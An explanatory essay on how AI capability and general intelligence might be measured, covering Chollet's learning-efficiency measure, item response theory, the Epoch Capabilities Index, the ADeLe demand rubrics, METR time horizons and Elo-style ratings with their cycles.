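Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with finite energy that tries to learn infinitely many tasks can devote almost none of it to each. They expect a system that both predicts how proteins fold and folds laundry to be worse at proteins than a specialist. This argument assumes that effort devoted to one task doesn't help with the others, but learning to read makes a person better at both law and cookery. The paper acknowledges that training on several tasks can help when they share a structure and hurt when they compete. How much generality reduces performance is therefore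 an empirical question, and the answer may differ between sets of tasks.

They want AI researchers to replace the goal of generality with that of building systems that can learn to beat humans at anything humans do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure progress by how fast a system learns. They don't define "useful" and say their argument doesn't depend on the definition. But a measurement would, because a tester has to pick the tasks.

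### Many goals and no single line

Even if people agreed on a list of tasks, that might not be enough to give a single measure of intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. An intelligence is more general if it covers a wider range of goals and environments. To turn this into a number, somebody has to sort tasks into types, give each type a weight, and choose a formula for combining the scores. The formula might give a low total to any system that fails badly at something important, however well it does elsewhere. If one set of choices gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, they argue, another set that is about as plausible will give a very different figure.

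In Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view, using humans as the standard doesn't solve the problem. People are good at learning languages but poor at abstract logic, and they can't work out a hundred digits of π in their heads. Almost all human plans would fail in the deep sea or the middle of the sky. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think judging a self-driving car by how well it plays in a chess tournament would be as unfair as a dolphin judging people by how well they cope in the dolphin's environment.

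Still, Chilson and Schwitzgebel concede that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric". If almost every reasonable weighting puts humans ahead of a chess machine, then the ranking isn't arbitrary, even though the size of the gap is. Their argument counts against a scale that gives every system a number, but it allows a partial ranking, in which some pairs of systems have a clear order and others have none. The number of pairs with a clear order depends on how strongly different abilities correlate, and they think the correlation is weak between species and, to some extent, within them.

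### Arithmetic in the market and on paper

Researchers can test how much an ability depends on the situation by giving the same person the same problem in two settings. *Mathematics in the streets and in schools* (Nunes, Carraher and Schliemann, 1985) reports such a test with five children aged 9 to 15 who worked as street vendors in Recife, Brazil. The researchers first acted as customers, asking what several items would cost together or how much change they would get, and the children answered 98% correctly. They later gave each child a formal pencil-and-paper test based on problems that child had already solved in the market. The children got 74% right when the problems came with a short story and 37% right when they were bare sums.

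One 12-year-old sold coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each. When a customer wanted four, the child started from 105 for three, added 35 for one more and correctly answered 140. On paper, the same child multiplied 35 by 4 using the method taught in school, carried a digit wrongly and wrote 200.

Five children is a small sample, but a study of more than 1,400 children in India, by the economists Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo and their colleagues, found something similar. MIT News reported in 2025 that children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi could do the arithmetic their work required but struggled with the same kind of problem in the abstract form that schools use. According to Deccan Herald, schoolchildren with no experience of selling either couldn't solve the market problems or took too long over them, even with pen and paper.

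These results support the relativists, since anyone who had seen only one of the two tests would have badly misjudged how these children would do on the other. But *The Untapped Math Skills of Working Children in India*, an earlier paper on the same subject, found that many working children could also calculate the price of goods they didn't sell. They had learned to handle a class of problems wider than those at their own stall but narrower than arithmetic as a whole. It is also possible that they had a more general ability that the written test concealed, because the test required school notation as well as arithmetic.

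### Chollet's measure of learning

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) proposes a way to measure intelligence relative to a class of problems. Chollet cites the no-free-lunch theorem, as he did in his essay two years earlier, but adds that it gives all problems equal weight and that the problems of our universe don't fit that assumption. As evidence that people are specialised, he points out that they are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a crude rule that always goes to the farthest point. He compares general intelligence to physical fitness, which tends to help a person at many sports but wouldn't let anyone survive on Venus.

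Chollet distinguishes intelligence from skill, because developers can "buy" skill. They can write the solution into a program themselves, or they can supply so many examples that the program only has to find the stored case most like the current one. With unlimited examples, he argues, even that crude method could master any video game. His measure therefore asks how efficiently a system turns what it already has into new skills:

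I = average over tasks T in the scope of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

The scope is the set of tasks considered. For each task, θ is the skill level that counts as solving it, and ω is the value the tester places on solving it. C is a curriculum, the series of situations and feedback from which the system learns, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only curricula that lead the system to a solution, so a system that learns the task only some of the time scores lower.

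The other terms are amounts of information. Chollet measures them with Kolmogorov complexity, as fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task.

P stands for priors, the part of the solution that the system contains before it starts learning. Knowledge unrelated to the task hardly counts.

E stands for experience, the relevant information that the system receives during training and has not yet absorbed. If a slow learner needs a hundred lessons, all hundred count as experience. If a fast learner needs only ten but receives all hundred, the other ninety don't count, because it learns nothing new from them.

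Generalization difficulty (GD) is the share of the real solution that is still missing when the shortest program that would have been perfect during training is combined with the system as it was before training. In one of Chollet's examples, a learner sees that −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". A very short program that answers "true" only for numbers above zero fits both, but it mislabels the next number, −0.1, which is "true". A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one would get this right. Chollet concludes that the simplest account of the past can be a poor preparation for the future, whereas Legg and Hutter's measure favours agents that look for simple explanations.

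Suppose that ω, θ and p(C) are all 1, that GD is 0.4 and that two systems both start with priors of 0.2. One needs 0.3 of experience to solve the task, so it scores 0.4/(0.2 + 0.3), or 0.8. The other needs 0.6, so it scores 0.4/(0.2 + 0.6), or 0.5. A third system has the whole solution built in, so its GD and its score are both 0. Deep Blue would therefore score about zero even if chess were the only task in the scope. Legg and Hutter also gave it a low score, but they did so because it could only play chess.

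It is odd to call a system unintelligent because it already knows what to do. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people mean by the word. Chollet's partial answer is that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, and the skill is evidence of intelligence. We can't make that inference about a machine, because its developers may have done the learning. He also says his definition is meant to be useful and need not be the only correct one.

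### How much relativity remains

Unlike an IQ score, a system's score on Chollet's measure doesn't depend on how others do, but the tester still has to make many choices. The tester assigns each task a value ω, which Chollet calls subjective, and a tester who wants to measure human-like intelligence would give no value to tasks that are irrelevant to people. Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale because he thinks human tasks are the only scope that researchers can meaningfully assess at present. The tester also chooses the skill threshold. A system can also score higher simply because it had a better teacher.

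The choice of reference machine also affects Chollet's measure, though perhaps less than it affects Legg and Hutter's, because Chollet uses ratios of program lengths. If the solution is 10,000 bits long and the translator between two machines is 100 bits, switching machines can change the priors for that solution by only about two percentage points. The score can still change by more than that, because experience is summed over many steps of training, so small differences can add up, and because a different program may be the shortest solution on the new machine.

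Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because they depend on Kolmogorov complexity. For practical comparisons, Chollet recommends choosing systems with similar priors and tasks that all of them can learn, and finding which system needs the least experience to reach a set level of skill. To compare systems with people, he would start from the knowledge that humans seem to be born with, such as a basic understanding of objects, small numbers and the goals of others. He designed the ARC puzzles to require only this knowledge.

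Goldfeder and colleagues say that their proposal is closest to Chollet's, but they object to his use of humans as the benchmark and to the word "general", since he admits that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. A less obvious difference is that they measure how fast a system learns, while Chollet measures how much information it needs. OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players at the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play in less than a year by playing many games at once, so it learned quickly but needed a huge amount of experience. A game company that can simulate as many matches as it likes may care only about the time training takes, but a hospital with records of forty patients who have a rare disease needs a system that can learn from forty cases.

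## The case for measuring ability against the demands of tasks

Testers can accept that every score depends on the choice of tasks and still correct for it by measuring how hard the tasks were. A high-jump result of two metres makes sense without a list of the other jumpers or of the heights the judges set, because the bar and the jump are measured in the same unit. Psychometricians, who study how to measure mental abilities, look for a similar scale for tests, on which the difference between a test-taker's ability and a task's demand gives the chance of success. A percentage score would still depend on the test, as the relativists say, but a system's measured ability would be the same whether it took an easy test or a hard one.

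### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Item response theory provides the usual formula:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

P is the chance of success, θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, a is a slope, and e is a constant, about 2.718. The chance of success depends only on the slope and the difference between ability and difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. It approaches 100% as ability rises above difficulty and 0% as ability falls below it, following an S-shaped curve called the logistic function.

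Take a system with an ability of 1 and a slope of 1. On a benchmark whose questions have a difficulty of −1, the difference is 2, and 1/(1 + e^−2) is 0.88, so the system scores 88%. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 3, the difference is −2 and the same system scores 12%. (Difficulties can be negative because zero is only a reference point, as it is in Celsius.)

The formula can also be used to work out ability from a score and a difficulty. Suppose one pupil scores 73% on a test of difficulty −1 and another scores 50% on a test of difficulty 1. A score of 73% means that ability exceeds difficulty by 1, so the first pupil's ability is 0. A score of 50% means that ability equals difficulty, so the second pupil's ability is 1. The second pupil is more able despite the lower score, and we can tell this even though the two pupils never answered the same question.

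The slope determines how quickly success turns into failure as questions get harder.

| Ability minus difficulty | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope 0.5 | 27% | 38% | 50% | 62% | 73% |
| Slope 1 | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Slope 2 | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

A question with a steep slope separates test-takers whose ability is just below its difficulty from those whose ability is just above it. A shallow slope can mean luck has a large effect on who answers correctly. When the formula describes a whole benchmark instead of one question, a shallow slope usually means the benchmark mixes easy and hard questions.

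With a slope of 1, each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by 2.7. Someone with even odds (a 50% chance) would have odds of 2.7 to 1 (73%) with one more unit and 7.4 to 1 (88%) with two. Because each unit multiplies the odds by the same amount, the scale looks like an interval scale, though it is disputed whether the units correspond to anything outside the formula.

Measuring ability against the demands of tasks requires an estimate of how difficult each task is. In ordinary educational testing, thousands of pupils answer the questions, and a computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce the pattern of right and wrong answers. The measure still depends on a comparison group, since a question counts as hard because those particular pupils tended to fail it. AI researchers have tried this method, and have also estimated difficulty from written descriptions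 of what a task requires or from the time people need to do it.

### Difficulty from the scores of AI systems

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the progress of AI, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number for each model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Their equation is item response theory with a whole benchmark in place of a question:

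score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is the logistic function, C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. The computer starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all together until the equation's predicted scores are as close as possible to the models' actual scores.

The paper uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs have no score. The method can still compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link those tests. An invented example with slopes of 1 shows how.

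| | Benchmark P | Benchmark Q |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 88% | 50% |
| Model Y | 50% | not tested |
| Model Z | not tested | 73% |

Model X took both tests. Its capability is 2 units above P's difficulty and equal to Q's, so Q is 2 units harder than P. Model Y's capability equals P's difficulty. Model Z's capability is 1 unit above Q's difficulty, so it is 3 units above Y's capability. Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because such models do little to link the tests.

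The example also shows why old scores change. Suppose a new model W scores 73% on P and 50% on Q. Judging by W alone, Q is only 1 unit harder than P. The estimated gap therefore ends up somewhere between 1 and 2, and Z's lead over Y shrinks, although neither has answered another question. A new benchmark can have the same effect, because every model that takes it adds another link.

The data also can't fix where the scale starts or how large its units are. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the differences unchanged, so the equation fits exactly as well as before. Halving all the capabilities and difficulties while doubling the slopes makes no difference either. Ho and colleagues therefore choose one benchmark, a test of common sense called WinoGrande, and give it a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5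 has 2.65, which correspond to predicted WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. The paper acknowledges that a capability of 2.6 means little by itself, and it suggests thinking in familiar steps such as the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5. (The published index uses the same method but rescales the numbers.)

Difficulty estimates are least certain for the newest benchmarks. With a slope of 1, a model 5 units below a benchmark's difficulty would score 0.7%, and one 7 units below would score 0.1%. On a hundred questions, both would usually get none or one right, so the scores hardly distinguish a gap of 5 units from one of 7. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks.

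The equation gives slopes to benchmarks but not to models. As a result, the predicted curves of two models never cross, and the model with the higher capability should score higher on every benchmark. In practice, though, Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't capture everything and say they chose it for simplicity.

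### Demand from written rubrics

In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues use 18 scales instead of one, and they rate a question's difficulty with written rubrics rather than by who gets it right or wrong. There is a rubric for each kind of demand, which describes every level and gives three sample questions for it. Eleven rubrics cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and judging what one does and doesn't know. Five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover things that make a question harder without requiring more of those abilities or more knowledge.

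One of these two is atypicality. A system is less likely to have memorised the answer to an unusual question, so it probably has to work the answer out. The other is volume. Suppose a question contains ten easy additions and counts as correct only if all ten are right. A system that gets each addition right 95% of the time will get all ten right only about 60% of the time, even though each addition is still easy. The researchers separately recorded how hard each question is to guess, since random guessing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right.

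They collected 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks, and the AI model GPT-4o rated every question on all 18 rubrics. To check the ratings, five people rated a sample, then revised their ratings until they reached a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 conventionally counts as good. The rated questions make up the ADeLe battery (short for "annotated demand levels").

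A tester then gives a system the battery and finds, for each kind of demand, the level at which the system succeeds half the time. If the system fails a question that requires a little chemistry and a lot of logic, it may have failed because of the logic. So for each point on the chemistry curve, Zhou and colleagues drop every question that has another demand higher than its demand for chemistry. The natural science ability they report for Llama-3.1-405B is based on less than a quarter of the battery.

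The result is a profile of 18 abilities that a tester can compare with the demands of a new task. In the researchers' simplified example, a system has four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system's second ability is two levels below the demand, so we should expect it to fail and can explain why. A system with the same average level but different strengths might succeed.

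The profiles of 15 language models showed patterns that an overall score would hide. Knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models that reason at length before answering did better at logic and mathematics and, more surprisingly, at understanding other minds.

The ratings also show what the tests measure. Many benchmarks turned out to require abilities that their designers had not set out to measure, or to cover only a narrow range of the ability they had. This helps explain how one model can score above 90% on one test of reasoning and below 15% on another, as reported in Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary by some of the researchers. If both tests measured the same ability with a slope of 1, a difference in difficulty of about 3.9 units would produce scores of 90% and 15%. So the two results needn't conflict about whether the model can "really" reason, because they may place it at the same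 point on the scale.

The most important evidence for the method is how well it predicts success on questions a system has not seen. For each system, Zhou and colleagues trained a small statistical model, which they call an assessor, to estimate the chance of a correct answer from a question's 18 demand levels and its guessability. They compared it with predictors that work directly from the question's text, including language models given extra training for this task. On new questions from familiar benchmarks, the assessor was about as good as the best of these at separating successes from failures. Its probabilities were considerably more accurate. For example, when it estimated a 70% chance of a correct answer, the system was right closer to 70% of the time. On tasks and benchmarks it had not been trained on, the assessor was substantially better than the best alternative.

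Microsoft reports that these predictions are about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. That figure is hard to judge alone, because if a model answers 70% of questions correctly, anyone who always predicts success will be right 70% of the time. The advantage on unfamiliar tasks is stronger evidence that the predictor has learned what makes questions hard, since one that had learned only the quirks of particular benchmarks should do badly on new ones.

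However, this success supports the demand ratings more than the ability scores. The assessor learns from thousands of a system's right and wrong answers, without having to reduce them to 18 ability scores. Zhou and colleagues say that a tester can also predict success by comparing ability and demand profiles, but that a powerful assessor is the better option. We can therefore be fairly confident that the rubrics capture something about questions, but somewhat less confident that a score like "4.3 in natural science" captures most of what matters about Llama.

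### Difficulty from human working time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on self-contained tasks that a computer can mark. If several people succeed, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, so one hour and four hours average to two. AI systems then attempt each task several times, with roughly the same instructions and tools.

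The curve for each system has a familiar form:

P = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the system's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope. This is item response theory again, with log t as the difficulty and log h as the ability. Because of the logarithms, raising the horizon from 5 to 10 minutes counts as the same improvement as raising it from 5 to 10 hours.

In this formula, each system has its own slope, β. The horizon at 80% success is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so a system with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 3 hours if β is 1, but only about 71 minutes if β is 0.6. The ranking of two systems can therefore reverse between 50% and 80%, as it does for the two systems with crossing curves in the invented example at the start.

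A time horizon measures task length by how long the tasks take people, though it is often misread as the length of time for which an AI can work alone. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a two-hour task in half an hour. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. When METR looked at its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it had always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

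The shape of the fitted curve can affect the horizon in odd ways, as METR (2026) showed in a note on its own modelling. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, but it occasionally failed very short tasks. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell to 9 hours, because the fitted curve became steeper and reached 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon rose, as it should, almost doubling to over two hours. A measure of ability should not fall because a system got more answers right, so these figures are better read as rough summaries of a curve than as exact quantities.

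### The time horizon at the end of 2026

Horizons have grown quickly. In METR's figures from January 2026, they were about three and a half minutes for the two versions of GPT-4, about three and a half hours for GPT-5, and a little over five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the exact number literally, because the suite had few very long tasks and the models could already do most of its tasks. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

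METR published a new version in November, with much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 in METR's original data.

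Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, which was already a weakness of the older suite. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the older suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. By METR's analysis, about 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and about 80% of estimates within a factor of 4. The tasks with the longest recorded times are probably shorter than they appear, because tasks whose lengths were overestimated are more likely to be among them. Correcting for this might lower the horizons of the best models in early 2026 by around 30%, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

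Other errors understate horizons. METR counts only the times of people who succeeded, which makes a task look shorter if many others gave up. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The claim that horizons are doubling every few months is therefore better supported than any particular model's estimated horizon in hours.

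Difficulty for AI also doesn't rise evenly with the time a task takes humans. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose at all between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take 30, while outside that range it rose roughly as METR assumes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

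A horizon also applies only to the kind of task in the suite. METR compares its timed workers to new hires or freelancers, who lack an experienced employee's knowledge of a project, and it describes its tasks as cleaner than most paid work. For the November update, it added some tasks that depend on judgment. One asked models to design an evaluation that METR could use in its research, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. The best model, Opus 5.5, was "borderline above the bar", while every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) adds that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

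The gap may be very large for everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI. Naam found that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as the horizon on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. Faisal gives the real-work horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. These ratios are shaky because Naam got the extrapolated horizons by converting Epoch's index into METR's hours, which adds errors. But OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on the tasks its employees assign than on METR's original suite.

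Epoch found a similar gap, which Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, when it tested six models on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it sets for employees, although two were at the top of Epoch's index. A model can be the most capable on a scale and still fall short of what a particular job demands, so its place on the scale is of limited use to an employer until someone has put the job on the scale too.

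### What each scale is still relative to

A finished model like GPT-5 doesn't change from month to month, but its score on the Epoch index can change whenever Epoch adds a model or a benchmark. This is because the index estimates the abilities of all the models and the difficulty of all the benchmarks together. It corrects for the difficulty of tests, but the correction depends on which systems took them.

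ADeLe's scores don't depend on other AI systems, because the tester works out each system's abilities from that system's answers alone. Adding harder questions should not change the scores much either. If a later version added questions at levels 7 and 8, which the current one lacks, an old system would fail nearly all of them, as its curve already predicts. Zhou and colleagues call the scale absolute for this reason. It is still relative to the people who wrote the rubrics, since they decided what counts as level 4, and the researchers accept that there is no true level to check the ratings against. If GPT-4o rated every question half a level too high, every system's abilities would come out half a level too high, but the rankings would stay the same. A rubric that exaggerated the demands of only some kinds of question would distort the results more.

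METR also fits each system separately, so adding a new model doesn't change the old horizons. The scale does depend on the people METR timed. If they had all taken twice as long, every horizon would double, but the ranking of the systems and the doubling time would stay the same. An error that grew with task difficulty, however, would change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger workers, who would finish them faster than typical professionals, but couldn't test this without more data from METR. If so, the times for the hardest tasks are too short, and the horizons of the best models have grown faster than the chart shows.

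METR's scale also depends on its choice of tasks, which a shared scale is supposed to prevent. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Some of this was chance, and most of the new estimates were within the old margins of error, but METR thinks the new tasks probably also had a slightly different mix of difficulties. Changing the mix would make no systematic difference if human time captured everything that makes a task hard for an AI, so two tasks that each take a person an hour can apparently differ in difficulty for an AI.

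The scales partly agree, which is one reason to take them seriously despite all this. Ho and colleagues compared their capability index with METR's time horizons and found that a linear fit between capability and the logarithm of the horizon accounted for 85% of the variation. One scale estimates difficulty from AI systems' scores and the other from how long tasks take people, so they could easily have disagreed. However, newer models tend to do better on both, and any two measures that rise steadily over the same years will correlate. Comparing models released in the same month would be a harder test of whether the scales agree.

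### When one strength replaces another

Separate scales for separate demands work best when the demands are independent, but often they aren't. In the ADeLe battery, questions that require a lot of logical reasoning also tend to require a lot of abstraction, with a correlation above 0.8. If a system fails such questions, it is hard to know which ability it lacked. Dropping questions on which another demand is higher only partly solves this, because it leaves questions on which two demands are equally high. Zhou and colleagues reply that the correlation reflects the benchmarks they drew on, and that even with a correlation of 0.8, some questions can be high in one demand and low in the other. Test designers could write more questions of that kind.

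Substitution is a harder problem. Suppose a question demands knowledge and reasoning, both at level 3. An all-rounder has both abilities at level 3, while a specialist has knowledge at level 5 and reasoning at level 1. Under the logistic formula with a slope of 1, their chances of answering correctly depend on how the two abilities combine.

| | Weaker ability decides | Abilities add up | Stronger ability decides |
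|---|---|---|---|
| All-rounder | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Specialist | 12% | 50% | 88% |

Each rule is right for some tasks. Working out a drug dose requires both the medical formula and the arithmetic, so success depends on the weaker ability. A student asked to prove a theorem from the textbook can either remember the proof or find one, so the stronger ability may be enough. Depending on the rule, the specialist can be far worse than the all-rounder, equal to it or far better, even when both systems' abilities and the levels the question demands stay the same.

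Zhou and colleagues' example with four abilities follows the first rule, since one shortfall is enough to predict failure. Their assessor has no fixed rule because it is trained on each system's own successes and failures, which may partly explain why it predicts better than a direct comparison of abilities with demands. Epoch's index comes closer to the second rule, since a model that is strong at code and weak at images gets a score somewhere between the two.

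METR's scale rates tasks by how long they take people, so it can make a task look harder than it is for an AI that can substitute knowledge for research. A person may spend most of a three-hour task reading documentation that an AI already knows, and METR notes that AI agents need to look up fewer things than people do. The three hours are then a poor measure of what the task demands of the AI.

METR also disagrees with Zhou and colleagues about whether time is a demand. ADeLe's volume rubric is proportional to the logarithm of the time a competent person would need, which is almost exactly how METR measures difficulty. Zhou and colleagues count volume among the things that make a question harder without requiring more ability, as with the ten additions. METR tries to exclude such cases. It would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because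 a thousand people could divide them up. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated program, where each repair reveals a new problem and the worker has to remember what has already failed. Such a task demands more than a short one, but you can't tell from working hours alone whether the extra demand is for memory, planning or persistence.

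## The case for measuring capability against opponents

A rubric can rate how hard a chemistry question is, but the difficulty of a chess game depends on the opponent. A grandmaster is harder to beat than a beginner and will also look for the other player's weaknesses. Many people who study games therefore treat capability in a contest as a relation between players. On this view, testers can record only who beats whom and how often, and a rating summarizes those records.

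### From wins to ratings

Elo's formula turns the ratings R of two players into a prediction:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A's rating is 200 points above B's, the exponent is −0.5 and A should win 76% of the time. Under a common rule for updating the ratings, A gains about 8 points for beating B and loses about 24 for losing. If the ratings are right, A wins about three times as often as B, so A's gains and losses cancel out on average. The equation for A's chance of winning is the same as in item response theory, with the opponent's rating in place of the question's difficulty.

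The Bradley–Terry model makes the same predictions from a strength s for each player:

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

In the Bradley–Terry model, a player of strength 3 beats a player of strength 1 three times in four. An Elo rating is a logarithm of this strength, scaled so that 400 extra points multiply strength by ten and about 120 double it. Having twice someone's Elo rating means nothing, because the zero is arbitrary. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* explains that Bradley–Terry strength, however, is a ratio scale of winning odds. A player with zero strength always loses, and doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning against every opponent.

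This is a strong claim about the world, because it requires odds to multiply. If B beats A at odds of 2 to 1 and C beats B at 3 to 1, then C has to beat A at 6 to 1.

Even when the odds do multiply, they measure winning, which may not be quite the same as being good at the game. The *y-axis* essay notes that the stronger side wins more reliably in tennis than in football. The best chess engines find moves that no person would, but according to the essay, they never lose to humans mostly because they never make clear mistakes, which is only one part of being good at chess.

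### Cycles and copies

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time. Such contests are called intransitive, and the simplest example is rock-paper-scissors. A's odds against B are 4 to 1, and so are B's against C, so A should beat C at 16 to 1, but A loses to C at 4 to 1. If every pair plays equally often, each player wins half its games, so all three get the same rating. The ratings then predict 50% for every pairing, which is off by 30 percentage points each time.

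Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues proved in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) that Elo ratings can reproduce a set of winning chances exactly when, for every three players, the odds of A against B, B against C and C against A multiply to 1. In the example they multiply to 64, so no Elo ratings can reproduce those chances.

They also showed that copying a player can change the ratings of the others. If an identical copy of B joins the pool and every pair again plays equally often, the best-fitting ratings (set to average zero) are these:

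| | A | B | Copy of B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| After | +53 | 0 | 0 | −53 |

A has not changed, but it now has two opponents that it usually beats. The new ratings give A a 65% chance of beating C, but it still wins only 20% of their games. In a pool made up almost entirely of copies of B, A's predicted chance of beating C would reach 94%.

Cycles also occur among real programs. Balduzzi and colleagues found one among the Go program Zen and two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, one with a neural network that evaluates positions and the other with a network that suggests moves.

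| | Actual | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position-judging version beats move-suggesting version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Move-suggesting version beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats position-judging version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo ratings pick the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. The last column comes from a remedy that the same paper proposes.

### Ratings that allow for cycles

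In its simplest form, multidimensional Elo gives each player a rating and a point (x, y) on a plane. The prediction depends on the difference in ratings plus an extra term, x_A × y_B − y_A × x_B. If A, B and C have equal ratings and their points are evenly spaced anticlockwise around a circle, this term favours A over B, B over C and C over A. This improves the predictions but no longer produces a single ranking. Adding copies can still distort multidimensional Elo, as *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out, so *Re-evaluating Evaluation* offers a different remedy for them.

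That remedy is Nash averaging. It uses a game in which two managers each secretly choose a player to send into a match, at random if they like and with any probabilities. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither manager can gain by changing only their own. In the cycle, each manager should send A, B and C a third of the time, because if one sends A more often, the other can gain by sending C more often. A player's Nash average is its average result against this equilibrium mix. All three players score zero, which is correct because none of them is best. If a copy of B joins, the two Bs share B's third and no score changes. If one player beats everyone else, both managers always send that player, and the others' scores depend only on how they do against it.

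One drawback of the method is that a small change in the results can make a score jump. In one of the paper's examples, a three-player cycle gradually acquires a fixed order of strength. The players stay tied until the differences in strength pass a certain size, and then one player's score suddenly drops to the equivalent of losing at odds of 4.5 to 1. The equilibrium also depends on which players are in the pool. When Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to 54 Atari video games, counting the games as contestants too, humans tied with the best AI agents. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* objects that such an equilibrium may rest on only a few tasks, however much data the testers have.

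Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) proved in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, the difference between two players' ratings decides the result. In the cyclic part, each player's wins against some opponents balance its losses against others. The researchers call an individual player's performance "meaningless" in a purely cyclic game.

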